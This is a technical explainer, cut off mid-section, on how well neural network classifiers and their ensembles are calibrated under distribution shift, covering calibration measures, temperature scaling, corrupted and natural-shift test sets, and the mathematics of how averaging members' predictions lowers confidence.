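# Calibration of neural network ensembles under distribution shift, and the effect of training members on different data augmentations

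## The basic terms of calibration and ensembles

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class it has learned. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its *confidence*. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the share of predictions that are correct. When a classifier is calibrated, a confidence of 95% means a 1 in 20 chance of error.

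Networks often lose this property when test inputs differ from the training data. Consider a hypothetical classifier trained on sharp photographs that is right on 95% of new ones, with an average confidence of 95%. If new photographs contain the sensor noise common in poor light, it may still give its chosen class 95% while being right only half the time. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested 14 networks on small photographs with added noise and found that average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.38. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski et al., 2026) tested 16 pretrained networks on satellite and aerial images with simulated sensor noise. At the third of five noise levels, mean accuracy had fallen from 0.84 to 0.15 and almost every network had become overconfident. Overconfidence matters in practice because people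 may not question a wrong answer given at 95% confidence, whereas low confidence gives them the chance to step in (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*).

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed estimating uncertainty by training several networks separately and averaging their predicted probabilities. Stickland and Murray (2020), in *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, proposed altering the training images differently for each network.

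### Confidence, calibration and accuracy

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, a *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

softmax(z)ₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For three classes with logits 3, 1 and 0, the softmax probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the classifier predicts the first class with confidence 0.844. The softmax formula does not guarantee that predictions with this confidence are right 84% of the time.

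Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state the condition for perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence. Of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right, and the same must hold at every other level. A classifier is *overconfident* when its average confidence is above its accuracy and *underconfident* when it is below. Subtracting accuracy from average confidence gives a signed gap, positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. (Some authors subtract the other way round, which flips the signs.)

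Underconfidence is less well known than overconfidence, but it can be just as large. Kalita and Singh trained the final layer of one image classifier for only 50 steps. The classifier was right on 79% of the test images, but its average confidence was 0.255. Anyone who acted only on predictions with confidence above 0.5 would discard many correct answers.

That classifier also shows that an accurate model is not necessarily calibrated. Nor does calibration guarantee accuracy. Suppose that 70% of the images in a test set show dogs and 30% show cats, and a model ignores the image and always returns 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for cat. Its confidence is always 0.7 and it is right 70% of the time. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) calls such predictions "perfectly calibrated but uninformative". They match the class frequencies but are useless for deciding which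 images to trust the model on. A calibration figure is therefore of little use without the model's accuracy.

### Expected calibration error and the reliability diagram

No test set contains enough predictions at a confidence of exactly 0.83 to count how many of them are right. The usual way round this is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare averages within each bin. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

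ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of predictions, |Bₘ| the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) the share of those that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) their average confidence. Guo and colleagues, Stickland and Murray, and Lehmann and colleagues all used 15 bins of equal width.

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions: 60 at confidence 0.95, of which 51 are right, and 40 at confidence 0.65, of which 26 are right. Accuracy in the first bin is 51/60 = 0.85, a gap of 0.10. In the second it is 26/40 = 0.65, which leaves no gap. So

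ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06,

or 6% in the papers that report percentages. Average confidence over all 100 predictions is 0.83 and accuracy is 0.77, so the signed gap is 0.06 as well.

The two measures agree here only because no bin is underconfident. If 32 of the 40 predictions in the second bin were right instead, its accuracy would be 0.80 and it would be underconfident by 0.15. Overall accuracy would rise to 0.83, equal to average confidence, so the signed gap would be zero. ECE would double to 0.12, because taking absolute values stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling. ECE measures the size of the miscalibration and the signed gap measures its overall direction, so a reader usually needs both.

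Guo and colleagues typically found calibration errors of 4% to 10% when they tested networks on data like the training data. The 16 networks of Lehmann and colleagues averaged below 4% on undisturbed images, but at the third level of sensor noise seven of them were above 60%. Differences that large are safe to interpret, but small ones need more care because the choice of bins can influence the result, as *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) notes.

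A *reliability diagram* plots the same bins, each as a bar or point, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Bins below the diagonal are overconfident, and bins above it are underconfident. In the first worked example, the bin at 0.95 has a height of 0.85, below the diagonal, and the bin at 0.65 lies on it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few images.

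Guo and colleagues used such diagrams to compare two networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The bars for LeNet, a small early design with five layers, ran roughly along the diagonal. The bars for a ResNet with 110 layers fell well below it, although the ResNet was more accurate. This result made overconfidence a standard topic in deep learning, but Gillis and Trappenberg note that newer designs are often better calibrated than the ones in that early work.

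### Distribution shift and unknown classes

*Clean data* are test data from the same distribution as the training data. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the distributions of test and training inputs. It has many everyday causes, such as a change of mammography scanner, tissue-staining protocol or wildlife photography location, all of which Roschewitz and colleagues studied. For controlled experiments, researchers mostly use a *corrupted test set*, a standard test set with added noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage at graded severities. Kalita and Singh's noisy photographs came from CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of the ten-class CIFAR-10 collection.

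Shift nearly always reduces accuracy, but a classifier whose accuracy drops from 0.95 to 0.60 under noise can remain calibrated if its confidence falls to match. Ovadia and colleagues describe this as the ideal behaviour, because a user who sees confidence drop can allow for the lower accuracy. The problem in the opening example is that accuracy fell but confidence did not.

All this assumes that the shifted input still belongs to one of the classes the network learned, as a noisy image of a dog does. An image of a letter, given to a classifier that has learned only the ten digits, belongs to none of its classes. There is then no meaningful accuracy to compare confidence with, and the task becomes detecting that the input is outside the learned classes.

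A classifier can be poorly calibrated and still be fairly good at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, because detection depends only on how its confidences are ordered, while calibration depends on their actual values. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%, which is absurd as a probability of being correct. But a randomly chosen digit still received higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

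### Ensembles

An *ensemble* is a group of networks that make one joint prediction, and each network in it is a *member*. For every input x, the ensemble averages the probabilities that its M members give to each class y:

p(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y | x)

The ensemble's joint prediction is the class with the highest average predicted probability across its members, and that average is the ensemble's confidence. *Diversity* is how much the members' predictions differ on the same input, and averaging would change nothing if they were all identical.

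In a *deep ensemble*, the members have the same architecture and training data, but each starts from different random weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also shuffled the order of the examples, and found that these two sources of randomness made the members differ enough. They also tried bagging, an older method in which each member trains on its own random resample of the data, but it made the results worse. A resample contains on average only 63% of the distinct training examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data.

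They recommended five members by default. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, going from one network to five cut the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1%, and adding five more lowered it only to 18.7%. Five members need five times as much training, storage and computation as one.

Some substitutes for a full ensemble need less computation or memory. *Monte Carlo dropout* trains a single network and averages its predictions over many runs, each with a different random selection of units switched off. *BatchEnsemble* keeps one weight matrix per layer for all members and gives each member two short vectors that rescale the matrix's rows and columns. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the shared matrix has a million weights and each member adds 2,000. Members that share so many weights may behave very similarly, and Gillis and Trappenberg cite recent evidence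 that they do.

### Data augmentation and soft labels

*Data augmentation* is training on altered copies of the training examples. For images, random left-right flips and crops are routine. A rotated or slightly blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the network should give the same answer as for the original. *Augmentation severity* is the strength of the alteration, such as whether an image is rotated by 2° or 15°.

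Two augmentations matter especially for calibration. *AugMix* blends several randomly altered versions of one image and keeps its label. *Mixup* blends two different training images and blends their labels in the same proportion. In the notation of Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, it replaces an example (xᵢ, yᵢ) with

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ,

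where (xⱼ, yⱼ) is another training example and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.7, a cat and a dog become a faint double exposure with the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog".

That label is a *soft label*, a training target that spreads probability over several classes. An ordinary label y puts 1 on the true class and 0 on the rest. *Label smoothing* also produces soft labels, but without changing the image. It takes a small share ε of the probability and spreads it evenly over all C classes, so the target becomes (1 − ε)y + ε/C. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the true class gets 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01.

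The difference matters because training pulls the network's probabilities towards the target. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as confidence in the true class rises towards 1. With the smoothed label above, the loss on that example is lowest at a confidence of 0.91 and increases beyond that point. AugMix leaves the label unchanged, so it doesn't discourage high confidence in this way.

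### Temperature scaling

Augmentation and soft labels act during training. *Recalibration* leaves the trained network as it is and corrects its probabilities afterwards. The most widely used method, according to *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026), is still *temperature scaling*, which divides all logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

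softmax(z/T)

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, one below 1 sharpens them, and T = 1 leaves them unchanged. The logits 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give a confidence of 0.844 at T = 1, 0.629 at T = 2 and 0.980 at T = 0.5. Temperature does not change the order of the classes, so the prediction and the accuracy stay the same.

T is the value that minimises the average of −log p on labelled examples not used in training, where p is the probability the network gives to the true class. This penalty grows steeply as p approaches 0, so a network that is often confidently wrong gets a temperature above 1. The fit takes a fraction of a second. Guo and colleagues reported that fitting this one parameter reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100.

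Temperature scaling assumes that the held-out examples used to fit the temperature T come from the same distribution as the test data. In practice the held-out set is usually clean, because nobody has labelled examples of a shift that hasn't happened yet. T then corrects the network's overconfidence on clean data, and the same value applies to every later input, however noisy.

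## How calibration is tested on corrupted and shifted data

Corrupted test sets are cheap to make because the original images already have labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C from the ImageNet validation images. It has 15 types of corruption in four groups:

| Group | Corruptions | Examples of real causes |
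|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | poor light, bit errors |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | a moving or badly focused camera |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | ice on the lens, changing daylight |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG | enlarging a small image, file compression |

Each type of corruption comes in five severities, so there are 75 damaged versions of every image. The mildest may be hard to notice, and the strongest can make the object almost unrecognisable. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same scheme to the 10,000 test images in each CIFAR collection, which gives 750,000 images per set. Researchers use all three sets only for testing and train the networks on ordinary images.

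### How the scores are averaged

Some corruptions are harder than others at the same severity. Fog, for instance, usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore add up a network's error rates over the five severities of each corruption and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early image classifier. The average of these ratios over the 15 corruptions is the *mean corruption error*. On CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, most papers skip the division and average the raw error rates.

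To measure calibration, Wen and colleagues calculated the ECE separately for each corruption type and severity, then averaged the results. Pooling the predictions before calculating the ECE can hide miscalibration. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.8 on every image but is right on 70% of foggy images and 90% of brightened ones. Its ECE is 0.10 on each set, so the average is also 0.10. Pooling equal numbers of predictions from the two sets would give an accuracy of 0.8 and an ECE of zero.

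A single average also hides how calibration changes with severity. A model whose ECE is 8% at every severity can have the same average as one whose ECE rises from 2% to 20%, but the two would call for different precautions. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) reports ECE at each severity of CIFAR-100-C. The ECE of its own implicit ensemble stayed near 5–6% throughout, while that of a deep ensemble passed 16%. The ranking of classifiers can also depend on severity, as *CNS-Bench* (2025) found when it compared them at seven strengths of the ImageNet-C contrast corruption.

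### Keeping the test corruptions out of training

A corrupted test set is meant to represent unforeseen corruptions. If a network was trained on Gaussian noise, its score on Gaussian noise shows only how well it handles a corruption from its training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich warn that fitting the test corruptions directly would lead researchers to overestimate robustness. They supply four additional corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

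Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) followed this rule when they designed AugMix. They removed contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness changes from the list of operations, along with Cutout, which blanks out part of the image, and they used no noise or blur.

Removing identical operations may not be enough, as Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. Overlaying several slightly shifted copies of an image produces an effect like motion blur, and networks trained on these overlays did much better on motion blur without being trained on it. Mintun and colleagues then trained networks with 512 combinations of simple augmentations and used the internal features of a trained network to measure how close each combination's nearest samples came to each test corruption. The rank correlation between this distance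 and the error rate was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

They also built a new version of CIFAR-10-C from ten corruptions chosen to look unlike the original ones. A network with ordinary training had almost the same error on both sets, 27.0% on the old one and 27.1% on the new one. Error rose from 11.1% to 16.0% with AugMix, and from 17.0% to 23.8% with an augmentation that adds patches of noise. So AugMix still helped a great deal on the new corruptions, but part of its advantage on the original set came from using augmentations that resemble the corruptions in that set.

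These are error rates, not calibration errors, but a network that is right more often at the same confidence is also less overconfident. The problem is especially relevant to ensembles whose members train on different augmentations, because covering more kinds of alteration makes it more likely that one of them resembles a test corruption. In one of Mintun and colleagues' experiments, a very small share of training images similar to the test corruption was enough to keep the error low.

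A related problem is that images collected from the web already include blur, noise and JPEG damage. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C is no longer an unfamiliar test for networks trained on such images. They propose six deliberately artificial distortions instead, such as rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. The objection is much weaker for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR or ImageNet.

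### Natural shifts

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift *synthetic* if someone made it by modifying existing images, and *natural* if the test set contains only unmodified images. Natural-shift test sets usually contain images from a new place or device, or a new kind of picture.

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of such test sets, includes photographs from camera traps, motion-activated cameras that ecologists use to count animals. The test photographs come from different locations from the training photographs, so light, camera angle, vegetation and the frequency of each species differ. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) used this set, with 182 species and 95,945 test images, and two others from WILDS. One has satellite images that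 differ in date and region, and the other has medical images from different hospitals.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduces ImageNet-R to test changes of style. The dataset has 30,000 pictures that show objects from 200 ImageNet classes in other forms, such as toys. ImageNet-Sketch also tests changes of style, by replacing photographs with sketches. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports an ECE above 55% for uncalibrated ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-Sketch.

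Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts. The only intervention that helped on several natural shifts was training on larger and more varied data, but it did not always work.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, in street scenes. Across models, average performance on the 15 synthetic corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with performance in real bad weather and darkness. The match varied a lot between conditions:

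| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The two studies' results can be reconciled because they tested different kinds of real-world shift. Agnihotri and colleagues compared simulated weather with real weather, while the natural shifts in Taori and colleagues' study were mostly newly collected photographs and video frames, which need not look like noise or blur. Both results fit a suggestion by Mintun and colleagues that robustness carries over when the synthetic and real changes look alike, although Mintun and colleagues did not test this on real-world damage.

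Both studies measured accuracy rather than calibration, so neither shows whether a low ECE on CIFAR-10-C predicts a low ECE in a new hospital. Roschewitz and colleagues measured calibration on natural shifts directly. Synthetic tests are better suited to controlled comparisons because every severity uses the same photographs and labels, so any change in ECE comes from the corruption. In a new hospital, the scanner, the patients and the frequency of disease may all change at once, which makes it hard to tell which caused the miscalibration.

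### Weaknesses of ECE

Even on a well-chosen test set, the result depends on how calibration error is measured. ECE uses only the probability of the predicted class. A doctor may also care about the second most likely disease, but ECE doesn't measure whether that disease's probability is accurate.

Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, show that the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. They tested histogram binning, a recalibration method that replaces each confidence with the accuracy of similar predictions on held-out data. They scored it with ordinary ECE and with a version that calculates the error separately for each class and then averages. On ImageNet they found:

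| Recalibration | ECE | Class-by-class ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.067 | 0.224 |
| Histogram binning | 0.015 | 0.181 |
| Histogram binning for each class | 0.083 | 0.156 |

By ordinary ECE, binning for each class is worse than no recalibration. By the class-by-class measure it is the best of the three.

Binning can also hide errors, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin can cancel. With 15 equal-width bins, the top one runs from 0.933 to 1. Suppose it holds 100 predictions at confidence 0.94, of which 99 are right, and 100 at 0.99, of which 94 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.965, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although each group is off by 0.05. This matters in practice because neural networks tend to be very confident, and Nixon and colleagues note that one or two bins typically determine most of the ECE.

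Narrower bins reduce this cancellation but leave fewer predictions in each bin, so chance inflates the measured error more. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, its accuracy will differ from 80% by about 3 percentage points on average, compared with 0.3 points for 10,000 predictions. Because ECE takes absolute values, these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that a squared version of the binned error has the same kind of bias, which becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of predictions.

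One partial remedy is to give every bin the same number of predictions. In Nixon and colleagues' tests, this made rankings less sensitive to the number of bins. *V-ECE* (2026) instead fits a function that corrects the probabilities, then uses that function to estimate the calibration error. The absolute-value form of this estimate is unbiased if the function correctly identifies which probabilities are too high and which are too low. Many other estimators exist, but *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) concludes that it is still unclear how to choose the best one for a limited test set.

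The *root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error* uses the same bins but squares the gaps before averaging:

RMS error = √( Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × (acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ))² )

In the earlier worked example, 60% of the predictions had a gap of 0.10 and the rest had none, so the ECE was 0.06. The RMS error is √(0.6 × 0.10²) = 0.077. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the RMS error is never below the ECE on the same bins, and values of the two measures cannot be compared with each other. Hendrycks and colleagues used RMS error for AugMix, with 100 predictions in each bin. With bins of that size, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated classifier an RMS error of about 0.04 at a confidence of 0.8.

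### The Brier score and negative log-likelihood

Two older measures need no bins. The *Brier score* is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, averaged over the test set:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

Here pᵢₖ is the predicted probability of class k for image i, and yᵢₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. (Some papers also divide by the number of classes.) *Negative log-likelihood* (NLL), which temperature scaling minimises on held-out data, is the average of −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the true class. Lower is better for both measures.

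Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that the true probabilities give the best expected score. ECE is not one, and a small example shows the difference. Two classifiers sort images into two classes, and each has the same confidence on every image:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.275 | 0.493 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.480 | 0.673 |

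Replacing A with B improves the ECE from 0.10 to zero, but the Brier score and NLL both get worse. In this two-class case with constant confidence, the Brier score splits into two parts:

Brier score = 2 × (confidence − accuracy)² + 2 × accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The Brier score splits into 0.020 + 0.255 for A and 0 + 0.480 for B. The first term measures miscalibration. The second depends only on accuracy, and above an accuracy of 0.5 it shrinks as accuracy rises. NLL can be split in a similar way, so both scores reward accuracy as well as calibration, and a better Brier score does not by itself show better calibration.

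NLL is also very sensitive to confident mistakes. If the true class receives a probability of 0.0001, the penalty is 9.2, about as much as for 13 predictions at 0.5. The Brier penalty for one image is at most 2, so the two scores can disagree. When Lehmann and colleagues applied temperature scaling and deep ensembles to satellite images with simulated cloud, the changes in the Brier score followed those in ECE, but the changes in NLL did not. The agreement with the Brier score is evidence that the changes in ECE were not caused by how the predictions were binned.

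### Should methods be compared after temperature scaling?

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that comparisons of NLL are fair only if every method uses its best temperature. Otherwise, a method may score better only because its default temperature was closer to its best one.

Classifier C has an accuracy and a confidence of 0.82. Without temperature scaling, its NLL is 0.471, lower than classifier A's 0.493. A temperature of about 1.7 lowers A's confidence to 0.85 and its NLL to 0.423. C is already calibrated, so scaling doesn't improve its NLL, and A now has the lower NLL of the two.

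Ashukha and colleagues found such a reversal on ImageNet when they combined a deep ensemble with *test-time augmentation*, which averages predictions over several altered copies of each test image. The augmentation worsened the ensemble's log-likelihood when measured before temperature scaling, but improved it when measured afterwards. To avoid giving up training data, they fitted the temperature on one half of the test set and scored the other half, then swapped the halves, and repeated this with five random splits.

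The argument for comparing methods after temperature scaling was limited to clean data, and it holds only partly under shift. Giving every method a temperature fitted on clean held-out data is still fair, since anyone can do this before deployment. However, Ovadia and colleagues found that this kept ECE low under mild corruption but not under strong corruption, where ensembles did better.

Fitting a new temperature on the corrupted images would hide differences in how well methods stay calibrated with the temperature fitted on clean images. Suppose the best temperature for one method rises from 1.5 on clean images to 3 on noisy ones, while for another it rises only from 1.2 to 1.3. If the temperature were refitted at every severity, the two methods might score the same. In practice there are no labels for the noisy images, so the clean-image temperature has to be kept, and only the second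 method would stay close to calibrated.

Refitting the temperature on shifted data still helps explain a method's advantage. If the advantage disappears after refitting, the method mainly corrected the overall level of confidence. Otherwise, it also improved accuracy or the way confidence varies between images. A thorough study would therefore report results with no temperature scaling, with a temperature fitted on clean data, and with one fitted on the shifted data.

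### Running the tests and reading the results

Researchers no longer need to write most of the code for these tests themselves. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library for PyTorch, a deep learning framework. The library includes CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, as well as deep ensembles, BatchEnsemble, Monte Carlo dropout and temperature scaling. Its standard classification routine reports accuracy, ECE, NLL and the Brier score, and it can draw reliability diagrams. Lightning-UQ-Box, a similar library, has 9 measures, compared with 26 in Torch-Uncertainty, and its only data is artificial toy data. Uncertainty Baselines is an alternative for TensorFlow, another framework.

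When a paper reports that a method improves calibration under shift, these points are worth checking:

- How many times did the researchers repeat the training with different random seeds? Wen and colleagues averaged over five seeds. A gain smaller than the usual variation between runs may be luck. Repeats are expensive for ensembles, since five runs of a four-member deep ensemble require 20 trained networks.
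- Are there results for clean data and for each severity? A method that lowers confidence everywhere can help at severity 5 and do harm on clean images.
- Do the controls match? Ovadia and colleagues checked whether ensembles did well simply because they were larger, by training single networks with twice as many filters. Under medium and strong shift, these were no better than the smaller networks. For an ensemble with a new augmentation, the matching controls are a single network with that augmentation and an equally large ensemble without it. If each member has its own augmentation, a further control is an ensemble whose members all train on the full mixture.
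- In which direction is the remaining error? ECE can fall from 0.10 to 0.05 while overconfidence turns into underconfidence. The signed gap shows this, and so do plots like those of Wen and colleagues, who subtracted confidence from accuracy in each bin.
- Did accuracy change? If accuracy on noisy images rises from 0.60 to 0.70 and confidence stays at 0.90, the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.20 although the network is as confident as before.

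## What averaging predictions does to confidence

Averaging the predictions of several networks usually raises accuracy and often lowers confidence. Both changes lower the signed gap (confidence minus accuracy). This tends to improve calibration if the members are overconfident, but makes the ensemble underconfident if they are already calibrated.

### Why an ensemble is never more confident than its average member

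Take a single image and let ŷ be the class that the ensemble predicts. The ensemble's confidence is the average of the members' probabilities for ŷ. No member gives ŷ a higher probability than its own top class, so

(1/M) Σₘ pₘ(ŷ) ≤ (1/M) Σₘ maxᵧ pₘ(y).

The right-hand side is the members' average confidence. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) bases its analysis of ensemble calibration on this inequality. The inequality holds for every image, so it also holds on average over a test set or any subset of it. It still holds when the members have unequal weights, provided that both sides use the same weights.

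The two sides are equal if ŷ is every member's top class. If even one member prefers another class, the ensemble's confidence is lower. Two members and two classes, A and B, are enough to see this:

| Members' probabilities for A | Members' confidences | Average confidence | Ensemble's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

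In the lower row, the second member predicts B with a confidence of 0.7. The ensemble predicts A, so this member contributes its probability for A, 0.3, to the average instead of 0.7. With two members, that difference of 0.4 makes the ensemble's confidence 0.2 lower than the members' mean confidence, at 0.6 instead of 0.8.

With three or more classes, the ensemble can predict a class that none of its members predicts. If one member gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the averages are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The ensemble then predicts the second class with a confidence of 0.4, although each member had a confidence of 0.5 in its own prediction.

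The limit is the members' average confidence, so an ensemble can still be more confident than some of its members. In the upper row of the table, the ensemble's confidence is 0.8 and the second member's is 0.7.

### Splitting the change into confidence and accuracy

Let c̄ and ā be the members' average confidence and average accuracy, and let C and A be the ensemble's. Adding and subtracting c̄ and ā in the ensemble's signed gap gives

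C − A = (c̄ − ā) − (c̄ − C) − (A − ā).

In words, the ensemble's overconfidence equals the members' average overconfidence, minus the fall in confidence, minus the gain in accuracy. The fall in confidence is never negative, because of the inequality above. The gain in accuracy can be negative, but it was positive in all the image tests described below.

Averaging can change confidence, accuracy and the signed gap between them only on images where the members choose different classes. When all members choose the same class, the ensemble chooses it too, so its confidence and accuracy match the members' averages.

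A small example makes the sizes concrete. Three members sort images into two classes. Each always has a confidence of 0.8 and is right on 80% of images, whichever class is the true one, so each is calibrated. Suppose also that their errors are independent. Then the ensemble behaves as follows:

| Members' predictions | Share of images | Ensemble's confidence | Ensemble's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
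| All three agree | 0.52 | 0.800 | 0.985 |
| Two against one | 0.48 | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| All images | 1.00 | 0.704 | 0.896 |

The ensemble's confidence is 0.096 lower than a single member's, and its accuracy is 0.096 higher. Each member is calibrated, so its confidence minus its accuracy is zero. For the ensemble, this difference is 0 − 0.096 − 0.096 = −0.192, which means the ensemble is underconfident by about 19 percentage points.

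The ensemble is underconfident even where all three members agree. Three independent members that choose the same class are almost certainly right, but if each has a confidence of 0.8, their average is still 0.8. Real networks trained on the same images share many of their mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence and the underconfidence is usually smaller.

The total shift from averaging is the fall in confidence plus the gain in accuracy. Averaging brings the signed gap closer to zero if the members are overconfident by more than half the total shift. With a total shift of 0.10, members that are overconfident by 0.12 give an ensemble that is overconfident by only 0.02. Members that are overconfident by 0.03 give an ensemble that is underconfident by 0.07, a larger gap than their own.

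### An exact formula for the effect of disagreement

The accounting above does not tell how the shift depends on the differences between members. For two classes, Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, give a formula that does. They define a score called *deviation from calibration* (DC):

DC = average of [(y − p)² − p(1 − p)]

Here p is the predicted probability of class 1, and y is 1 if that class is correct and 0 otherwise. The first term is the squared error, which is half the two-class Brier score as defined earlier. The second term is the expected squared error if p were the true probability. DC is positive when the squared error is larger than expected (overconfidence), negative when it is smaller (underconfidence), and zero for a calibrated classifier.

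If class 1 is correct in a fraction q of the cases where the prediction is p, the average of the bracket is (2p − 1)(p − q). For p above 0.5, this is the signed gap p − q multiplied by a weight, 2p − 1, that grows with confidence, so a gap of 0.1 counts for more at a confidence of 0.9 than at 0.6.

To see what averaging does, expand the bracket. Since y is either 0 or 1, y² = y, and the bracket becomes

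y − 2yp − p + 2p².

All terms except 2p² are constant or proportional to p, so they are the same whether one averages the members' predictions first or their scores. For the squared term the order matters. The average of the members' p² exceeds the square of their average p by the variance of their probabilities, so averaging the predictions lowers DC by twice that variance. Twice the variance is also the mean squared difference between members over all ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself. With weights wᵢ that add up to 1, this gives Rahaman and Thiery's identity:

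DC(ensemble) = Σᵢ wᵢ DC(pᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ × average of (pᵢ − pⱼ)²

In an ordinary ensemble every weight is 1/M. The subtracted sum is zero if the members are identical, and otherwise it is positive.

The members from the first example, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, provide a check. Suppose that class A is correct in 60% of such cases:

| Prediction | Squared error | p(1 − p) | DC |
|---|---|---|---|
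| Member at 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Member at 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Average of the two members' scores | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Ensemble at 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Two of the four ordered pairs match a member with itself, giving a difference of 0, and the members in the other two pairs differ by 0.2. The mean squared difference is (0 + 0 + 0.04 + 0.04)/4 = 0.02, and 0.14 − 0.02 = 0.12, as in the last row.

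Disagreement counts twice in this calculation because averaging both lowers the squared error and moves the prediction closer to 0.5, and each effect accounts for half of the fall in DC. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves the same result for a large family of scores that includes the Brier score with any number of classes. If the members' average scores match what their own predictions imply, the averaged forecast is underconfident by exactly twice the disagreement.

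### Calibrated members that always agree on the class

In the check above, both members predicted A, so the ensemble's average confidence did not fall. The signed gap stayed at 0.2, but DC fell because it also depends on how far apart the members' probabilities are when they predict the same class.

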